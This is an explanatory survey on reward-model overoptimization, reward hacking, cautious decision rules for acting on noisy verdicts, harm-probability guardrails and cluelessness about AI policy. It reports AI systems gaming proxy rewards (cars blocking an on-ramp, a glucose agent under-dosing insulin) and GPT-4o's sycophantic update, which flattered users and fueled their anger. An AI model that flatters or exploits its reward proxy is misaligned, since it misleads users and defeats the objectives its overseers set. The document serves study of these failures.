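More optimization helps until the slope changes sign. After that it does harm, although the proxy score keeps rising. With best-of-n, the entire gain is lost at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at about 150 answers and disappears at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can reach harmful distances more easily. Without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so training about 2.7 times as long as the best stopping point would erase the gain.

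Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

All the verdicts in this experiment had the right sign, because the gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as better. The errors came from how the smaller models scored answers unlike those they had been trained on. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, for example, a reward model may learn to treat longer answers as always better. Independent bell-curve noise alone wouldn't produce the downturn. By the formula for noisy scores given earlier, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher expected gold score, though the expected gain would be smaller than the proxy gain.

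Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons during training. If a developer trains a new reward model in each of k rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gain of βd log k and a best stopping distance k times as large. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

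Collecting more comparisons at the start helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. In standard deviations of the true reward, it is

√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 and a million allow 5.4. The divergence worth allowing is about 8 in the first case and 15 in the second. In their model, going further can't raise the limit, and with an imperfect reward model it risks doing harm.

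They tested how the best achievable gain depends on M, using up to 300,000 comparisons from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The gain followed the predicted curve closely, and a similar curve fitted when random noise had reversed a third of the verdicts. For their smallest proxy, however, growth proportional to log M fitted about as well as growth proportional to the square root of log M, though in both cases each additional comparison adds less than the one before.

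### Why the curve turns and when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the downturn geometrically. The title refers to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a chatbot can add useful detail and praise to its answers. The proxy is detail + praise, but the objective is detail − praise/2. There is only enough useful detail to add 1 unit, while praise can rise to 3. Training that always raises the proxy as steeply as possible goes like this:

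| Stage | Detail | Praise | Proxy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No more detail to add | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| More praise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| As much praise as possible | 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |

At first, detail and praise increase together, and the detail helps the objective more than the praise harms it. Once the detail reaches its limit, the only way to raise the proxy is to add more praise, so the objective falls. An agent in a larger problem likewise keeps running into limits on what it can do, and training has to change direction at each one. The new direction may be bad for the objective even if the original one was good.

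Optimizing a proxy doesn't always do harm. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents on proxy rewards in thousands of small random environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This happened less often when the proxy was close to the true reward.

They measure closeness by the angle θ between the two rewards, treating the weights in each as an arrow. If a designer knows that the angle is at most θ, the rule is to stop as soon as

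proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × the steepest possible rate of gain.

In the chatbot example, the angle is about 72°, so the threshold is sin 72°, or about 95%. The first stretch raises the proxy at the fastest possible rate, so training continues. Adding praise alone raises it at only 71% of that rate, so training stops with the objective at its peak of 0.5. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 30°, the threshold would be 50%, and training would continue. Continuing would be safe, because any objective within 30° of the proxy gives praise a positive weight.

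The rule prevented the downturn in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any objective within the angle would get worse, even if the real one would still improve. If the real objective were detail + 3 × praise, for example, stopping early would give 4 instead of 10. The rule also needs an upper bound on the angle, which is hard to justify when nobody can measure the objective, and an estimate of how often the agent visits each state.

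### Comparing with what the agent replaces

A proxy can be hackable even though optimizing it leaves everyone better off than before. The definition of reward hacking given earlier, from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), therefore compares the agent with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. *Correlated Proxies* counts a proxy as reasonable only if it correlates with the objective in the situations the base policy encounters.

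In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help control traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars block an on-ramp, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramp stay stuck. As with the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats, the correlation held in ordinary conditions but failed when people tried to exploit it.

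Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an agent does better than the base policy on the objective if

its gain on the proxy > √((1 − r²)χ²),

where the gain is in standard deviations and r is the correlation under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the states and actions the agent encounters differ from those under the base policy. At r = 0.8, the proxy gain must exceed 0.6 times the square root of the divergence. Someone who knows r can check this without measuring the objective directly.

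In RLHF, developers usually penalize changes in an agent's actions instead of changes in the states it reaches. This can miss small errors that accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. An agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward with the best setting of each penalty, where higher is better.

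| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Penalizing changes in actions prevented disaster everywhere, but it hardly improved on the base policy in the pandemic simulation and did slightly worse than it in glucose control. These are also the best results from a range of penalty weights, and choosing the best weight required access to the true reward.

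*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training the agent against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the objective, instead of only one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrects the proxy itself. It trains an agent on the proxy, collects judgments of whether the agent or a reference policy behaves better, and learns a correction from them. The correction changes the proxy as little as possible where the proxy already ranked the two correctly, and otherwise mainly lowers the score of the behavior that the proxy overrated.

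The repaired proxies matched or beat the alternatives in the same four environments, using fewer comparisons. Ordinal verdicts were enough here because they were about behaviors that optimization had actually produced. However, the verdicts came from a simulation that used the true reward, not from people. In glucose control, the results also eventually got worse when training ran longer than it had during the repairs.

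Doing worse than a baseline is a yes-or-no standard, so it treats a broken vase and a ruined city alike. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds a second reference point. *Baseline value* is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a random arrangement of the world at every moment. Orthogonal value is usually much lower than baseline value, because people have spent a long time improving the world and evolved to suit conditions such as the amount of oxygen in the air.

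If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that lowers the value to 99.9 and one that lowers it to 20 have both done harm, but the second has undone most of what made the world good for people. Marklund and colleagues prefer this scale to one that ends at the worst possible outcome, because a misaligned agent is more likely to ignore human preferences than to pursue their opposite. The definition makes clear that a sign alone can't identify a catastrophe, though it doesn't help an overseer detect one in advance.

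### Two incidents at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes a bug that reversed a training run. The researchers were using human preferences to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in a positive tone when a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for moving away from the original model, so the text remained fluent.

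The researchers had told the human labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. With the reward reversed, the model soon produced explicit text whatever the prompt. The labelers kept rating the text correctly, but each rating now made the model worse. This was equivalent to training with a checker whose J is −1. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting labelers stop training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

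The cause of the second incident was less obvious. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the thumbs data had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

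A small preference for agreeable answers would have mattered little to someone choosing between two replies. But when used as a reward, it applied to every answer in training, much like the judge's constant error of 0.02. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the different changes, so how much the thumbs data contributed is uncertain.

Testing the whole update together didn't reveal the problem either, because the tests had the same bias. Standard evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good.

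## Deciding whether to act on a verdict

The simplest rule for using a verdict is to act if the estimated effect is positive. OpenAI followed this rule when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o because its tests suggested an improvement. Researchers have proposed stricter rules, which avoid some harm by giving up some benefit. Each also requires information about the size of effects, which the verdict doesn't provide.

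### Requiring a positive lower bound

A company that wants to replace its current policy can often use its records to estimate how a new one would perform. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tried this on two small simulated tasks and on a digital marketing problem with real data. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ, and Thomas and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. If the minimum is the current policy's performance, a common version of the rule is to switch only when

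estimated improvement − c × standard error > 0.

If the errors follow a bell curve and δ = 5%, c is 1.645. Otherwise the company keeps its current policy, so it treats "not yet known" as a reason not to change. The table shows how often someone would act after 68 measurements with standard deviation s.

| True effect | Act if the estimate is positive | Act if the lower bound is positive |
|---|---|---|
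| +0.2s | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| −0.2s | 5% | 0.05% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates harmful choices of this size, but it also rejects half of the benefits of the same size. Across all effect sizes, the largest expected loss from harmful choices falls from 0.17 standard errors to about 0.008, while the largest expected loss from missed benefits rises from 0.17 to about 0.84. The stricter rule is therefore worse if good candidates are as common as bad ones and a missed benefit is as bad as an equal harm.

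The rule makes more sense when most candidates are harmful, but then it may not be strict enough. In the earlier example where only 2.3% of candidates help, it would cut the share approved from 31% to 2%, but more than nine in ten approved candidates would still be harmful. This is possible because the 5% limit is a share of the harmful candidates, not of the approved ones.

Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit on the chance of an error over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. At δ = 5%, that limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds. Keeping it at 5% over 100 rounds requires δ = 0.05% in each round, which doubles c and so requires four times as much data.

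The standard error can be misleading. If someone tries the earlier action with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and sees only gains, the estimated standard error is zero and the lower bound is +1, so the action passes the rule even though it is harmful on average. Someone who knows that a loss could be as large as 1,000 would need about 3,000 gains in a row to be 95% confident that the average effect is positive. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the size of the worst possible outcome.

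*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption, as when the bound comes from an ordinary t-test. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) proposes approximate bounds because some exact methods need large amounts of data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compares its own method with a lower-bound method, among others, at confidence levels of 10% and zero, which offer little or no protection.

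Caution also misses more improvements when the candidates are good. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested different values of c on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. Most of the new policies were improvements, so the less cautious values of c led to larger gains.

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the rule to over-optimization in best-of-n sampling. It chooses n from a list of candidates using past answers whose true quality is known. It calculates lower bounds that hold for every candidate at once, because picking the best of several separate bounds would favor candidates whose bounds were too high by chance. If no bound is positive, it keeps n = 1, which leaves the model unchanged.

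They tested this on school mathematics problems with a small language model and a reward model whose scores kept rising after accuracy started to fall. The lower-bound rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the n with the highest estimated accuracy, and both did much better than always using n = 256. But the estimates are less precise at large n, because few past answers resemble the ones the system would select. In a simulation, the margin of error was almost nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8.

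In 2019, Thomas and other researchers extended the approach to algorithms they call *Seldonian*. The user defines one or more kinds of undesirable behavior and sets a maximum probability for each. If the algorithm doesn't have enough data to meet those limits, it returns no solution. The user still has to decide how much of each behavior counts as undesirable, which is a judgment about size.

### Requiring every objective or model to agree

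A lower bound accounts for noise in the measurements, but it doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing. When the objective is uncertain, an overseer can approve an action only if it helps under every plausible objective. Suppose an AI system plans a town's traffic and doesn't know which of three objectives the residents care about. The table shows invented effects compared with doing nothing, each on its own scale.

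| Action | Safety | Travel time | Air quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limit | +8 | −1 | +5 |
| Build a bypass | +4 | +9 | −1 |
| Allow scooters for hire | −2 | +5 | +6 |

The rule forbids all three actions, although each does much more good by two objectives than harm by the third. Adding objectives makes the rule more likely to forbid an action. If an action has a 90% chance of helping by each objective, and these chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of helping by all ten.

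Sometimes a package of actions passes when none of its parts does. If the effects add up, lowering the speed limit and building the bypass together give +12, +8 and +4. Nobody could tell from the signs alone that the package passes, because the bypass has to save more time than the lower speed limit adds. The overseer could also tolerate losses of up to 1, which would allow either action by itself, but would then have to decide how large a loss is tolerable on each scale.

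Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply similar caution to an agent's models of how the world works. The agent gives each model a probability and updates it with experience. At every step it takes the most probable models until they cover more than a share β of the total probability, and then chooses the policy π that maximizes

the smallest value of V(π) among those models,

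where V(π) is the reward that a model predicts from following π, with later rewards counting for less.

A worst-case rule differs from unanimity because it compares the sizes of the values directly. Suppose one model values an action at 0.6 and the baseline at 0.9, while another values the action at 0.5 and the baseline at 0.2. The agent takes the action because its worst case is 0.5 and the baseline's is 0.2, even though the first model predicts a loss of 0.3.

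The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose for it. It does so when it estimates that the mentor would do considerably better, or when every action it could take would be worth nothing in the worst case.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it. For any such event within a broad class, some model matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Evidence from before the event can't distinguish this model from the true one. If the agent's set of models includes it, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

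The probability that this protection never fails is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of the model that predicts zero reward. If w is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.999995%.

The great advantage of this kind of pessimism is that designers don't have to describe a disaster in advance. But like an impact penalty, it discourages good changes as well as bad ones, so the agent would avoid an unprecedented medical cure just as it would avoid an unprecedented accident. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they don't prove how long that takes. The calculation is also infeasible for a rich set of models. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

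### Limiting the probability of harm

Another approach is to predict how likely an action is to cause harm and forbid it if the probability is too high. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that it is too dangerous for an AI system to make confidently wrong predictions about catastrophic harm.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) imagines a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. Averaging their predictions of harm can mask a correct warning from a minority. Using the highest prediction avoids this, but then even the least plausible theory can block any action.

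Their compromise is to use the highest prediction among theories that are plausible enough. They rank the theories by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a share α of the running total, meaning its own probability plus those of all the theories ranked above it. Here is an invented example:

| Theory | Probability | Share of running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
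| A | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 30% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 90% |

The average prediction is 5.4%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action if it used the average. With α at 5%, the guardrail keeps A, B and C, and forbids the action because C predicts 30%. With α at 1%, it would also keep D and use D's prediction of 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this cautious estimate.

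Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee required α to be below about 0.005%. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent earned little. With α close to one, it rejected few actions, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as using the average. They list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

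Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit on each action's chance of harm was 10%. Each game lasted up to 25 rounds, and if each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The right limit depends on what is at stake. If an action gains G when it goes well and loses L when it goes badly, its expected effect is positive only if the chance of harm is below

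G/(G + L).

An action that would either gain 1 or lose 1,000 has a positive expected value only if the chance of the loss is below about 0.1%. A guardrail with a limit of 5% would approve the action even if that chance were 1%, ten times too high. If "harm" means at least one death, the guardrail also applies the same limit to one death and a million deaths unless its designers set separate limits.

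*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would use such estimates to check the actions of other AI systems. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the proposal and add a baseline. Their guardrail withholds an answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

reaches a chosen threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).

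Comparing with a baseline avoids blaming an answer for harm that would happen anyway. But log-odds measure roughly proportional changes when probabilities are small, so the same threshold can allow very different amounts of harm. A threshold just above log 2 allows the chance of harm to rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10% to 18%.

Small approved risks can also accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, a one-in-a-million chance of harm becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers must check the total risk separately. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe. This assumption is false in cases like the self-driving car heading for an obstacle, where doing nothing leads to a crash.

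A guardrail also depends on the quality of its predictions. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method is very unlikely to produce a predictor that hides danger, because hiding it would take coordinated mistakes across many questions and training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. They give a bound on the probability of producing such a predictor, but can't calculate the quantities in it. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument depends on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

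### When even the sign may be unknowable

All these rules need either a record of similar actions or a reasonably complete set of theories about what might happen. Someone lobbying for an AI law or funding safety research may have neither. Some philosophers and people who work on AI risk think nobody can know whether such actions do more good than harm overall, a predicament they call *cluelessness*.

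*Quotes* collects recent discussions of how AI safety work can backfire. In it, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out that alignment research could draw people away from an approach that would have worked, or make them think the problem is closer to being solved than it is. Fixing the dangers that company leaders can easily see may also lead them to release powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to find hidden dangers.

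The podcast host Rob Wiblin adds that measures against losing control of AI often concentrate power, and measures against concentrating power often make it easier to lose control. Well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose a law would reduce that chance by a tenth but raise the chance of an equally bad seizure of power by 1 percentage point. The law would reduce the risk of losing control by 5 points if that risk is 50%, but by only 0.01 points if it is 0.1%. It does more good than harm only if the chance of losing control is above 10%, which is well within the range of estimates.

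Defenders of cluelessness object to settling on 12% and concluding that the law helps, because the evidence doesn't favor 12% over 8%, which would give the opposite answer. They prefer an *imprecise expected value*, an interval instead of a single number, which here runs from −0.99 to +4 points. On this view the law is better than doing nothing only if the whole interval is above zero, which is the unanimity rule applied to probabilities.

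An interval that includes zero is different from an exact tie. A small extra benefit would break a tie, but adding 0.1 points to this interval gives −0.89 to +4.1, which still includes zero.

The interval also leaves out consequences that nobody has thought of, a problem called *unawareness*. This hardly matters when someone eats a sandwich, because people know from experience what sandwiches do. The long-run effects of AI are much less familiar. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare us to altruists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never considered the benefits of science. The argument requires only that we have no good reason to think the unknown consequences cancel out, not that they are mostly bad.

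Sometimes we do have such a reason. Driving to work slightly changes who meets whom, and perhaps who is born, but it seems no more likely to produce a future tyrant than staying at home. Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this kind of symmetry resolves many worries about unforeseeable effects. The argument doesn't help when there are substantial reasons on both sides, as there are with the AI law.

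Critics of cluelessness reply that people have to choose anyway and should use their best guess, even if picking an exact number feels arbitrary. Nate Soares, whom *Quotes* cites, makes this point with a story about someone forced at gunpoint to name a precise minute. But having to pick a number doesn't mean the evidence supports it. Two people who pick 8% and 12% will make opposite choices about the law, and neither can show that the other is mistaken.

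Good forecasters make precise estimates that beat chance, for example about how long a war will last, without listing everything that could affect the outcome. This suggests intuition can handle a good deal of complexity. But these forecasts concern familiar kinds of events, and the forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, whereas nobody gets that feedback about an action's effect on the next thousand years.

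A more promising objection is that unanimity discards too much information. It treats an interval from −1 to +100 the same as one from −100 to +1, though the case for acting seems much stronger in the former. Comparing the midpoints, +49.5 and −49.5, would distinguish them. But midpoints have a problem of their own, which this example with three plausible sets of probabilities shows:

| Option | Expected value under each set | Midpoint of lowest and highest |
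|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| A, plus background events | 4, −10, 10 | 0 |
| B, plus background events | 1, −9, 11 | 1 |

The background events are worth 0, −10 and +10 whichever option someone chooses, yet including them reverses the ranking. People who favor graded comparisons can answer that this is less troubling than ignoring the difference between a range of −1 to +100 and a range of −100 to +1. They still need a rule for how much weight to give each set of probabilities.

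It may be better to judge an action by a narrower objective than its total effect on the future. Most people would help a stranger in agony without asking how this affects total future suffering. The main writer in *Quotes* finds this reasonable in everyday cases but is less confident about vegan advocacy, because its effects on wild animals through changes in land use may be about as predictable as its benefits to farmed ones. We can probably find out whether a law requiring AI companies to report security breaches reduces breaches over five years. If it does, that could be a good reason to support the law, but it wouldn't establish that the law improves the long-run future.

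Cluelessness isn't an argument for doing nothing, because if no option is better than another, inaction isn't better either. When the evidence is unclear, it makes sense to keep the baseline action if it has a good record, as an established medical treatment does, but leaving advanced AI unregulated has no such record. Keeping options open isn't neutral. Karnofsky warns that giving a government new powers could turn out badly, since nobody knows who will be in office when it uses them.

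### A checklist for relying on a sign

1. *Baseline.* What would happen otherwise? If doing nothing is also dangerous, a rule that defaults to it isn't cautious.
2. *Cost.* Does the benefit exceed the cost of acting, in the same units? If nobody knows, a positive sign isn't enough.
3. *Worst case.* How large is the worst plausible loss compared with the usual gain? If it is L times as large, its probability must be below 1/(L + 1).
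4. *Bias.* Could the measurements or judges all be wrong in the same direction? Test them on cases with known answers.
5. *Number of repetitions.* How many times will someone act on verdicts like this one? For k decisions, divide the acceptable chance of error by k, and measure their combined effect as well.
6. *Reversibility.* Can someone undo the action after seeing its effects? If so, try it on a small scale first. If not, demand stronger evidence before acting.
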